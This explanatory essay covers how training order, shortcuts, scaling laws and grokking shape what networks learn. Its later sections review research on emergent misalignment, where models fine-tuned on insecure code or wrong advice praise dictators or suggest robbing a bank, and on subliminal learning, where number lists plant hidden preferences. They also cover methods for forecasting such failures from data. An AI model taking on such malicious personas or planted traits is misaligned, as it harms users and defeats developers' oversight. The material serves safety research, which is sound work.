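Training can stop before a network has learned everything it could, so the order in which it learns patterns affects what it ends up with. Theorists can calculate this order exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions between them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review the standard result, which Saxe and colleagues published in 2014. With two layers, uncorrelated inputs and suitably chosen small starting weights, the network learns each independent relation between inputs and outputs separately, according to

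da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where s is the strength of the relation in the data, a is the strength the network has learned so far, and t is training time. Because a is also a factor on the right, learning is slow at first and then speeds up, and it speeds up sooner for strong relations.

If two relations have strengths 3 and 1 and both start at a = 0.001, then at time 2 the network has learned 98% of the strong one and 5% of the weak one. A single-layer network would follow da/dt = s − a and would always have learned the same percentage of both. The extra layer makes the network learn the relations one after another, though it does not let the network compute any new functions. Simon and colleagues list conditions that strengthen this tendency, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training steps.

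Ordinary networks show a similar ordering, called frequency bias. Any reasonably smooth function is a sum of slow and fast waves, and networks tend to fit the slow waves first. The clearest explanation applies to networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear regression, and the error in each component of the target shrinks with training time t as e^(−λt), where the rate λ depends on the architecture and the data. In the usual examples, slow waves have larger rates. If λ is 1 for a slow wave and 0.1 for a fast one, then at time 3 about 5% of the slow wave's error remains and 74% of the fast wave's.

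Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones, but they write that researchers have described such biases precisely only in very specific settings. One difficulty is that frequency depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. The addition network showed no preference for low frequencies because each number was a separate token, so the network had no information about which numbers were neighbours. If we renumber everything by multiplying by 14 modulo 113, the addition problem stays the same but a wave of frequency 14 becomes a wave of frequency 1, so no frequency is really lower than another for this network.

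Frequency bias concerns how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, so it also does not mean that image networks rely on blurred shapes. The networks that predicted race from X-rays still did so after researchers filtered out the broad shapes, which is compatible with frequency bias.

### When an easy feature crowds out a better one

If two features both predict the label, the one that reduces the error faster leaves less error for the other to correct. In the coloured-objects model, colour's weight would have reached 1 if colour were the only feature. With shape included and multiplied by 3, the error reaches zero when colour's weight is 0.1, and learning stops.

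An extra layer makes the effect much stronger. Suppose the model predicts u₁v₁·colour + u₂v₂·shape. The slope for each weight is now also proportional to the weight it is multiplied by, so a product that is already large grows faster. If all four weights start at 0.03 and the steps are small, colour's product grows about sevenfold while shape's grows about 370-fold. Shape then carries more than 99% of the prediction, compared with 90% before. A developer could not predict this difference just from the functions the model can compute, because the extra layer leaves them unchanged.

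Something similar probably happened with the collages, where every network relied on the handwritten digit. But there the researchers found out which picture was easiest to learn by training the networks. Nobody has a general way to calculate how easy a feature of an image will be to learn.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes a partial substitute. It argues that problems such as vision are unlikely to have a trivial solution, because evolution took millions of years to solve them and engineers have worked on them for decades. If a simple model seems to succeed, even on held-out data, it is most likely using a shortcut. A developer can therefore train a very small network first and treat a high score as a sign that the dataset contains a shortcut.

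A preference for simple functions can help a network on the rest of the problem it was trained on and hurt it when conditions change, which is when shortcuts usually fail. This warning is therefore compatible with the finding that the preference is what makes networks successful, because Mingard's networks were tested on the rest of the same small problem. A low score on the small-network test rules out only shortcuts that a small network can learn, and the cues to race in X-rays might be too subtle for one.

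### What scaling laws predict

Developers of large models can predict one quantity quite accurately before training. Within a family of similar architectures, the average error on held-out data falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. For data, the simplest form of this scaling law is

L = c·D^(−α),

where L is the error, D is the number of training tokens, and c and α are constants. If the error is 4.0 for one amount of data and 3.2 for ten times as much, the law predicts 2.56 for a hundred times as much. Developers have to estimate α from smaller models, because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, no theory can reliably calculate it from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

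A scaling law predicts a model's average error but not how that error is divided among different kinds of words. If grammatical words and names are equally common, an average error of 2.0 could mean an error of 1 on grammatical words and 3 on names, or 1.5 and 2.5. Scaling laws also predict abilities poorly. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.95, the error on each digit, −ln(p), falls from 0.22 to 0.05, and the model gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. To predict this improvement, a developer would need to know the future error on those particular digits, which contribute very little to the average.

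Some explanations trace scaling laws to power laws in the task. Suppose a text contains thousands of separate patterns, a few very common and most of them rare, and a model learns them roughly in order of frequency. Each pattern could be learned suddenly, and the average error would still fall smoothly because each one affects so little of the text. If this is right, a smooth error curve is not evidence that the model's individual abilities developed smoothly. A low error also doesn't identify the pattern responsible for it, since the orbit networks with short and long contexts both predicted well but represented different laws.

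### Sudden late generalisation

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and answering new ones correctly, as happened in the addition network. Partway through that network's training, a developer would have seen near-zero training error and no improvement in held-out error, and could reasonably have stopped training.

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation of the network to study this delay. They found that the part that adds with angles grew gradually while held-out performance was still poor, and that the network later removed what it had memorised. Gradual growth can produce a sudden change in accuracy. As a simplified example, suppose the memorised answers add as many as 2 points to a wrong candidate's score on new pairs, and the angle method's advantage for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 3. Accuracy can stay low until that advantage approaches 2,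 and then rise quickly.

A flat error curve doesn't prove that a network has stopped learning, and the right internal measurement can show progress before the error falls. But Nanda and colleagues could define that measurement only because they had already worked out the network's final algorithm. It is also unclear how often large models improve after such a delay. The classic examples are small networks trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, and a long delay is less likely when a model sees most of its data only a few times. Scaling laws make a different kind of forecast, based on the final errors of separate models rather than the curve of a single run.

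### Whether there can be a theory

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call learning mechanics. They think training is hard to understand because it is complex, since researchers can already record every weight, activation and slope. They expect the theory to describe averages over many weights and examples, much as the physics of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following individual molecules. Researchers would test its predictions by experiment.

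Some predictions about training already work. One concerns the curvature of the error, which is how fast its slope changes as the weights move. If the curvature in some direction is c and the step size is η, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηc. When c is greater than 2/η, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1, the steps overshoot further each time. In experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to it. Another result lets developers find a good step size on a small model and use it for a much wider one.

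Theory can also predict roughly how much the hidden units will change during training. In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units had to change a lot, and they lined up with the smaller network's three units. When the multiplier was 30, the error still fell, but the units hardly changed. A developer's choice of multiplier can therefore influence whether a network learns new features.

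*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, by Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl, is much less optimistic. It compares training to complex natural systems such as weather and animal populations, and identifies three properties that make training hard to understand.

The first difficulty is sensitivity to how training starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the rule xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), a simple biological model of population size. Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is 0.530, and starting from 0.52, it is 0.996. For neural networks, they focus more on the method for choosing starting weights than on the exact weights. In one study they cite, two methods that differed only in the range of the random weights led to test errors up to 12 percentage points apart. In another, a network trained successfully with one method and failed with the other.

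The second property is feedback. Each weight's slope depends on all the other weights, and changing that weight alters their slopes. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no usable formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network and have to rely on experiments, with the usual problems of biased designs and misused statistics.

Finally, training depends on the data and their order. In a study by Koh and Liang, changing one training image by an amount too small for people to see reversed a classifier's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that these properties are essential to how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

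Their argument is strong against predicting individual weights but much weaker against coarse predictions. Even with the population rule, about 41% of the values in a long run are below 0.1 or above 0.9 from almost every starting value, although nobody could say which ones without calculating them. Stein and Raidl accept that coarse predictions may be possible. They note that biologists can describe the size of predator and prey populations without following each animal, and they call the search for the right coarse description of machine learning promising.

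A result that depends on the method for setting the starting weights can still be predictable, because the designer chooses the method and theory can guide the choice. For example, a unit that adds up 400 inputs of size 1 with random weights of size s typically gets a total of about 20s, so the designer can keep the total near 1 by making s about 1/20. Designers once had to find such values by trial and error. Feedback between weights doesn't rule out prediction either. The two weights in the coloured-objects model affect each other at every step, and we could still calculate where they would end.

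The dependence on data is harder to answer. The coarse quantities that theory predicts best, such as average error and curvature, reveal little about what a network has learned, and Simon and colleagues concede that their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. Whether a network relies on colour or shape can still be a coarse fact. It was when shape was three times larger, and every start in a wide range led to the same answer. But when the features are evenly matched, small differences in the starting weights decide which one the network uses, and the fact is no longer coarse. To predict what a pneumonia detector will learn, a developer would have to know how much easier the hospital's token is to learn than the signs of disease, and she can't get that from the architecture or the training procedure.

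## Predicting what will be learned from the training data

A developer can spot some shortcuts by studying the data before training. For example, if she counts the pneumonia cases at each hospital, she will see that the hospital predicts the diagnosis. With a language model, she can read every training example and still fail to predict what the model will learn. In one experiment from 2025, training on flawed code made a model behave maliciously in general. In another, training on lists of numbers gave a model a preference for owls.

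### Insecure code and general malice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), models trained this way praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers want from a model.

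Control models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and those trained on flawed code showed little of it when the requests presented the code as material for a security course. The flawed code was nearly identical in the harmful and harmless datasets, so a developer who listed only the patterns in the code would have made much the same list for both.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect was specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. For example, when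 a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so datasets whose errors are hard to notice are not safer.

The share of bad data needed to cause misalignment depended on the subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but code required 75% bad examples. The effect was also easy to reverse. After 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned.

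### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

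One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the error because it makes bad advice more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a programmer is malicious. Malicious programmers put a flaw in half of their answers, and careful ones in 1% of theirs. After one flawed answer, the chance that the programmer is malicious rises to 34%, and after two, to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code for a course, a careful programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the chance would stay at 1%. Gradient descent does not calculate such probabilities, but if it has a similar effect, that would explain why the security course made a difference.

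Interventions support part of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a few persona directions in a model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection to find where such features come from. The documents most closely linked to the features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

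*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier training that made the model safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a single persona or direction is responsible for emergent misalignment. They compared the directions associated with misalignment in differently trained models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.77 between models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those trained on bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Changing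 the format but not the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts will bring out the misalignment. They used these activations to measure how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer of each model. The distance also depends only on the training prompts, not the answers, so secure and insecure answers to the same requests would give the same forecast. It can therefore indicate which prompts will bring out misalignment, but not whether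 a dataset will cause any.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They tried different learning schedules but found no convincing case where a model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as unresolved, because each explanation rests on a different combination of models, data and training methods.

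### Preferences hidden in numbers

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with the answers in the insecure code example, but that clue is missing in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) described. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then also preferred owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

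Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers could carry a preference. They measured the average change that the instruction makes in the teacher's activations,

v_teacher = E[ h(instruction, x) − h(neutral, x) ],

where h is the activation, x is a request for numbers, and the average runs over many requests. They averaged the change that fine-tuning makes in the student's activations in the same way. The two directions became closely aligned during training. In a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the similarity stayed around 0.1.

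Suppose that adding the owl direction to this model's activations also raises the probability of a 7 after a 4 from 10% to 12%. The teacher's lists then contain slightly more 7s after 4s than they otherwise would. A student with the same original weights can lower its error by shifting its activations in the same direction, which also makes it more likely to name owls when asked for its favourite animal. A model with other weights would probably match the extra 7s through a different change that has nothing to do with owls. The effect of training on these lists therefore depends on the student's original weights, and a person could not detect the preference for owls by reading the lists.

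Interventions again support the explanation. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the numbers transferred almost none of the preference. Undoing the trained student's change along its own learned direction removed over half of the effect but not all of it, so this direction is probably not the only cause.

Earlier explanations concerned where in the data the signal lies. One was that raising the probability of certain numbers also raises that of certain animal names, but transfer persisted when researchers trained only on numbers without such a link. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a later finding that the signal lies mainly in the few places where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. Ignoring those places in training mostly prevents transfer. This finding is compatible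 with the account by Blank and colleagues, which describes what the student learns from those places.

Blank and colleagues could also predict which preferences would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they added the teacher's direction to the untrained model and recorded how often it then named the animal. These rates correlated at 0.75 with the preferences of the trained students. The rate was zero for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. A developer can make this prediction only if she knows the teacher's instruction, which she would not learn from the numbers in the training data.

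The effect also depends on the training method. In open models, Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and that OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains its models.

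### Estimating the effect of individual examples

A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour may want to know which examples caused it. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate what would change if she removed one example and trained again. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, L(z, θ̂) the error on example z, n the number of examples, and f any quantity she cares about, such as the probability of a malicious answer. Removing z changes f by about

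Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here ∇L is the list of slopes of the error on z, ∇f is the list of slopes of f, and H is a table of the curvatures of the average training error. H⁻¹∇L divided by n is an estimate of how far the parameters would move, and multiplying it by ∇f converts this into a change in f.

Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for every case, its error on a training value y is (θ − y)²/2, and the training values are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 3. The curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will change θ by (3 − 6)/3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The approximation is inaccurate here because the removed example is a third of the data. With a thousand examples, the estimate would be off by 0.1%.

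The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that the error curves upwards in every direction around it. Large networks usually violate both assumptions, and even the coloured-objects model violates the second. Raising its weight on colour and lowering its weight on shape by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Engineers usually add a small constant to the curvatures to make H invertible, but the estimates then depend partly on that constant.

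Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace the calculus with repeated training. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on one test case. She then fits the linear equation

f(S) ≈ b + Σ cᵢ · 1(i ∈ S),

where S is the subset, 1(i ∈ S) equals 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the estimated effect of that example. The equation can then predict the output for subsets she has not tried.

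Both methods can fail to detect that examples teach the same thing. Suppose the coloured-objects model starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1, and its data contain two red circles. It returns 0.2 for a red circle if trained on neither, and 1 if trained on either or both. The best linear fit to these four cases has an intercept b of 0.4 and an effect of 0.4 for each circle, so it predicts 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 for no circles, one circle and two. An influence function for the model trained on both gives each circle an effect of zero, because the other is enough. Neither result shows that the model returns 1 only if it is trained on at least one of the circles. The same difficulty probably arises with emergent misalignment, where thousands of flawed answers teach much the same thing.

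Computing an influence function requires a trained model, and fitting a datamodel may require thousands of them. A developer who wants to forecast the first training run therefore needs a method that uses only the untrained model and the data.

### Simulating training with an average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this task Data2Behavior in *From Data to Behavior*. Their method runs the training examples through the untuned model and averages the last-token activations across examples at each layer. It then adds these averages, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, much as in the Othello experiments. The method uses the changed answers to predict what fine-tuning would do.

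They tested it on datasets built to make a model prefer one animal, place or politician, called the target. People and language models had removed every example visibly connected to the target. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named the target when asked for its favourite.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
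| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Three forecasts in the right direction are an achievement, since a keyword search and a language model that read the data both found nothing. But Wang, Xu and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the method reliably captures the direction and size of the change. The forecast for Reagan missed most of the increase, and the one for New York City had the wrong sign. The researchers also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't tell which value is best.

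The test on code is even less conclusive. It measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them. Training on secure code raised the rate from 40.75% to 47.85%, and training on insecure code raised it to 45.40%. The forecasts were 45.05% and 44.85%, respectively. The method correctly predicted a rise for both, but insecure code did no more harm than secure code on this measure, so there was no extra harm to predict.

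Forecasting took about 450 seconds for the panda data, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. As few as four examples were enough to predict the rise for Reagan, though every example in that dataset had the same bias. The researchers expect prediction to be harder with mixed data.

### Forecasts from reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, AlignmentForecastBench, with over 5,000 questions about 17 language models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

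Ten of the datasets contain subtle examples of one failure in one subject, such as tutoring that pads an essay to satisfy a marking scheme. Six contain only correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two collections of ordinary training data, most of them with 10%, 25% or 50% bad examples mixed in.

To find the right answers to the forecasting questions, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, asking each question 20 times. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the plan. The answer to a forecasting question is "yes" only if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning normally causes.

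They scored forecasters by AUROC, another name for the AUC used in the X-ray studies. If two "yes" questions get forecasts of 60% and 30%, and two "no" questions get 40% and 10%, the "yes" question has the higher forecast in three of the four yes/no pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The final test had 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine datasets, none of which the researchers had used to fit their forecaster. About 22% of the answers were "yes". Leading language models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability reached an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. Three of the leading models improved to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they also saw the results for weaker models trained on the same data.

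The researchers' own forecaster reached 0.801 by combining four signals:

- the base rate, which is how often the failure mode had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- coherence, a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes towards that failure
- breadth, the dataset's highest coherence rating for any failure mode
- susceptibility, the target model's rate of choosing the misaligned options before fine-tuning

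An agent first samples the dataset and writes a short report, which the rating model uses along with some of the examples. A logistic regression then combines the signals. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −1.97 + 0.96·base rate − 0.50·coherence + 2.40·breadth − 0.19·susceptibility.

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. If coherence and breadth are both one standard deviation above average, it is 48%. Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the minus sign on coherence doesn't mean that consistent bad data are safer. Leaving coherence out makes the forecasts no worse.

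The overall score hides what the forecaster is good at. The table shows versions fitted to slightly less data.

| Signals used | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and susceptibility | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 |

The base rate alone beats every directly prompted language model, but it gives the same forecast for every dataset, so a developer can't use it to judge which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. Reading the data helps with that judgment, but not with predicting which models and failures a given dataset will affect. The AUROC for that prediction is 0.841 with or without the two ratings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and corrects only weakly for the model. This approach would probably fail on subliminal learning,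 where the danger depends on the model and a person reading the data sees only numbers, but none of the 32 datasets tests that case.

Choosing a bad answer from a list is also different from behaving badly in a conversation. Chen and colleagues used their signals to remove suspect examples from a set of 1,000 ordinary chat conversations, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. The filtered model chose slightly fewer misaligned options than a model trained on all the data, but removing the same number of examples at random reduced that number more. In open-ended conversations run by the auditing program Petri, the researchers could not distinguish the filtered model from the unfiltered one.

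### How training on one value shifts others

Developers also train models on behaviour they want, and this can have side effects. For instance, training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects for 66 values taken from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave.

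Researchers trained separate copies of four base models on each of 49 values, using two methods. One method taught the model to prefer the response that fitted the value better, with 4,000 pairs of responses per value. The other was supervised fine-tuning on responses that followed the value. The researchers then tested each copy on situations in which two values conflict, and measured how often it acted on each of 66 values.

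If a model acts on value v₂ at a rate a before training on value v₁ and a′ afterwards, the effect is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the rate rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

Forecasting these effects requires a measure of how similar two values are. The best measures used the base model's activations. One of them takes the average activation for responses that support a value and subtracts the average for responses that oppose it. Two values are similar if the resulting directions are close. The rank correlation between this similarity and the measured effects was 0.45. A more obvious method is to compare the values' written descriptions, using a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, but its correlation was only 0.05.

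Even a perfect measure of similarity could not reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently from how training on kindness affects honesty. The researchers estimated that the highest possible correlation was 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, so a developer could use the similarity measure to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

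Some of the improvement came from using examples of behaviour, not from the activations. When the researchers applied the text program to sample responses instead of descriptions, its forecasts also became much better, though still worse than those of the best activation methods. Descriptions can hide similarities because two values can sound unrelated and still call for similar responses.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each of 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets whose values had similar activation directions were more likely to stick to those values after the researchers inserted a contrary response into the conversation (rank correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions did not clearly predict this.

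### Larger datasets and other kinds of training

These forecasts cover only small, focused datasets, with 1,000 examples at a time in AlignmentForecastBench and a few thousand in the value study. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the objection that narrow data don't realistically represent full training, which mixes many kinds of examples. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. But *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also cites a study in which harmless-looking data, such as outdated names for birds, changed the identity that a model seemed to adopt.

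The effects of reinforcement learning are harder to forecast because the model writes its own answers during training, so there is no complete dataset to read beforehand. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers and again found emergent misalignment. The version without safety training was affected more than the ordinary one, a difference they had not seen in supervised fine-tuning. A forecasting method fitted to results from supervised fine-tuning might therefore misjudge which models are at risk from reinforcement learning.

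There is even less evidence on pretraining. Vetter and colleagues started with features in finished models and searched for related documents, which is much easier than reading the documents first and predicting the features. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from the early stages of a pretraining run so that developers would not have to complete every run, but they have not tested this.

Someone also has to name the behaviour before any of these methods can forecast it. Data2Behavior needs a question about pandas, and the value study needs a list of values. Chen and colleagues propose using the breadth rating to predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, and testing this on failure modes left out of the forecaster's training. A high rating would give a developer reason to think the dataset is risky, but she would still have to audit the trained model to find out what it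 had learned.
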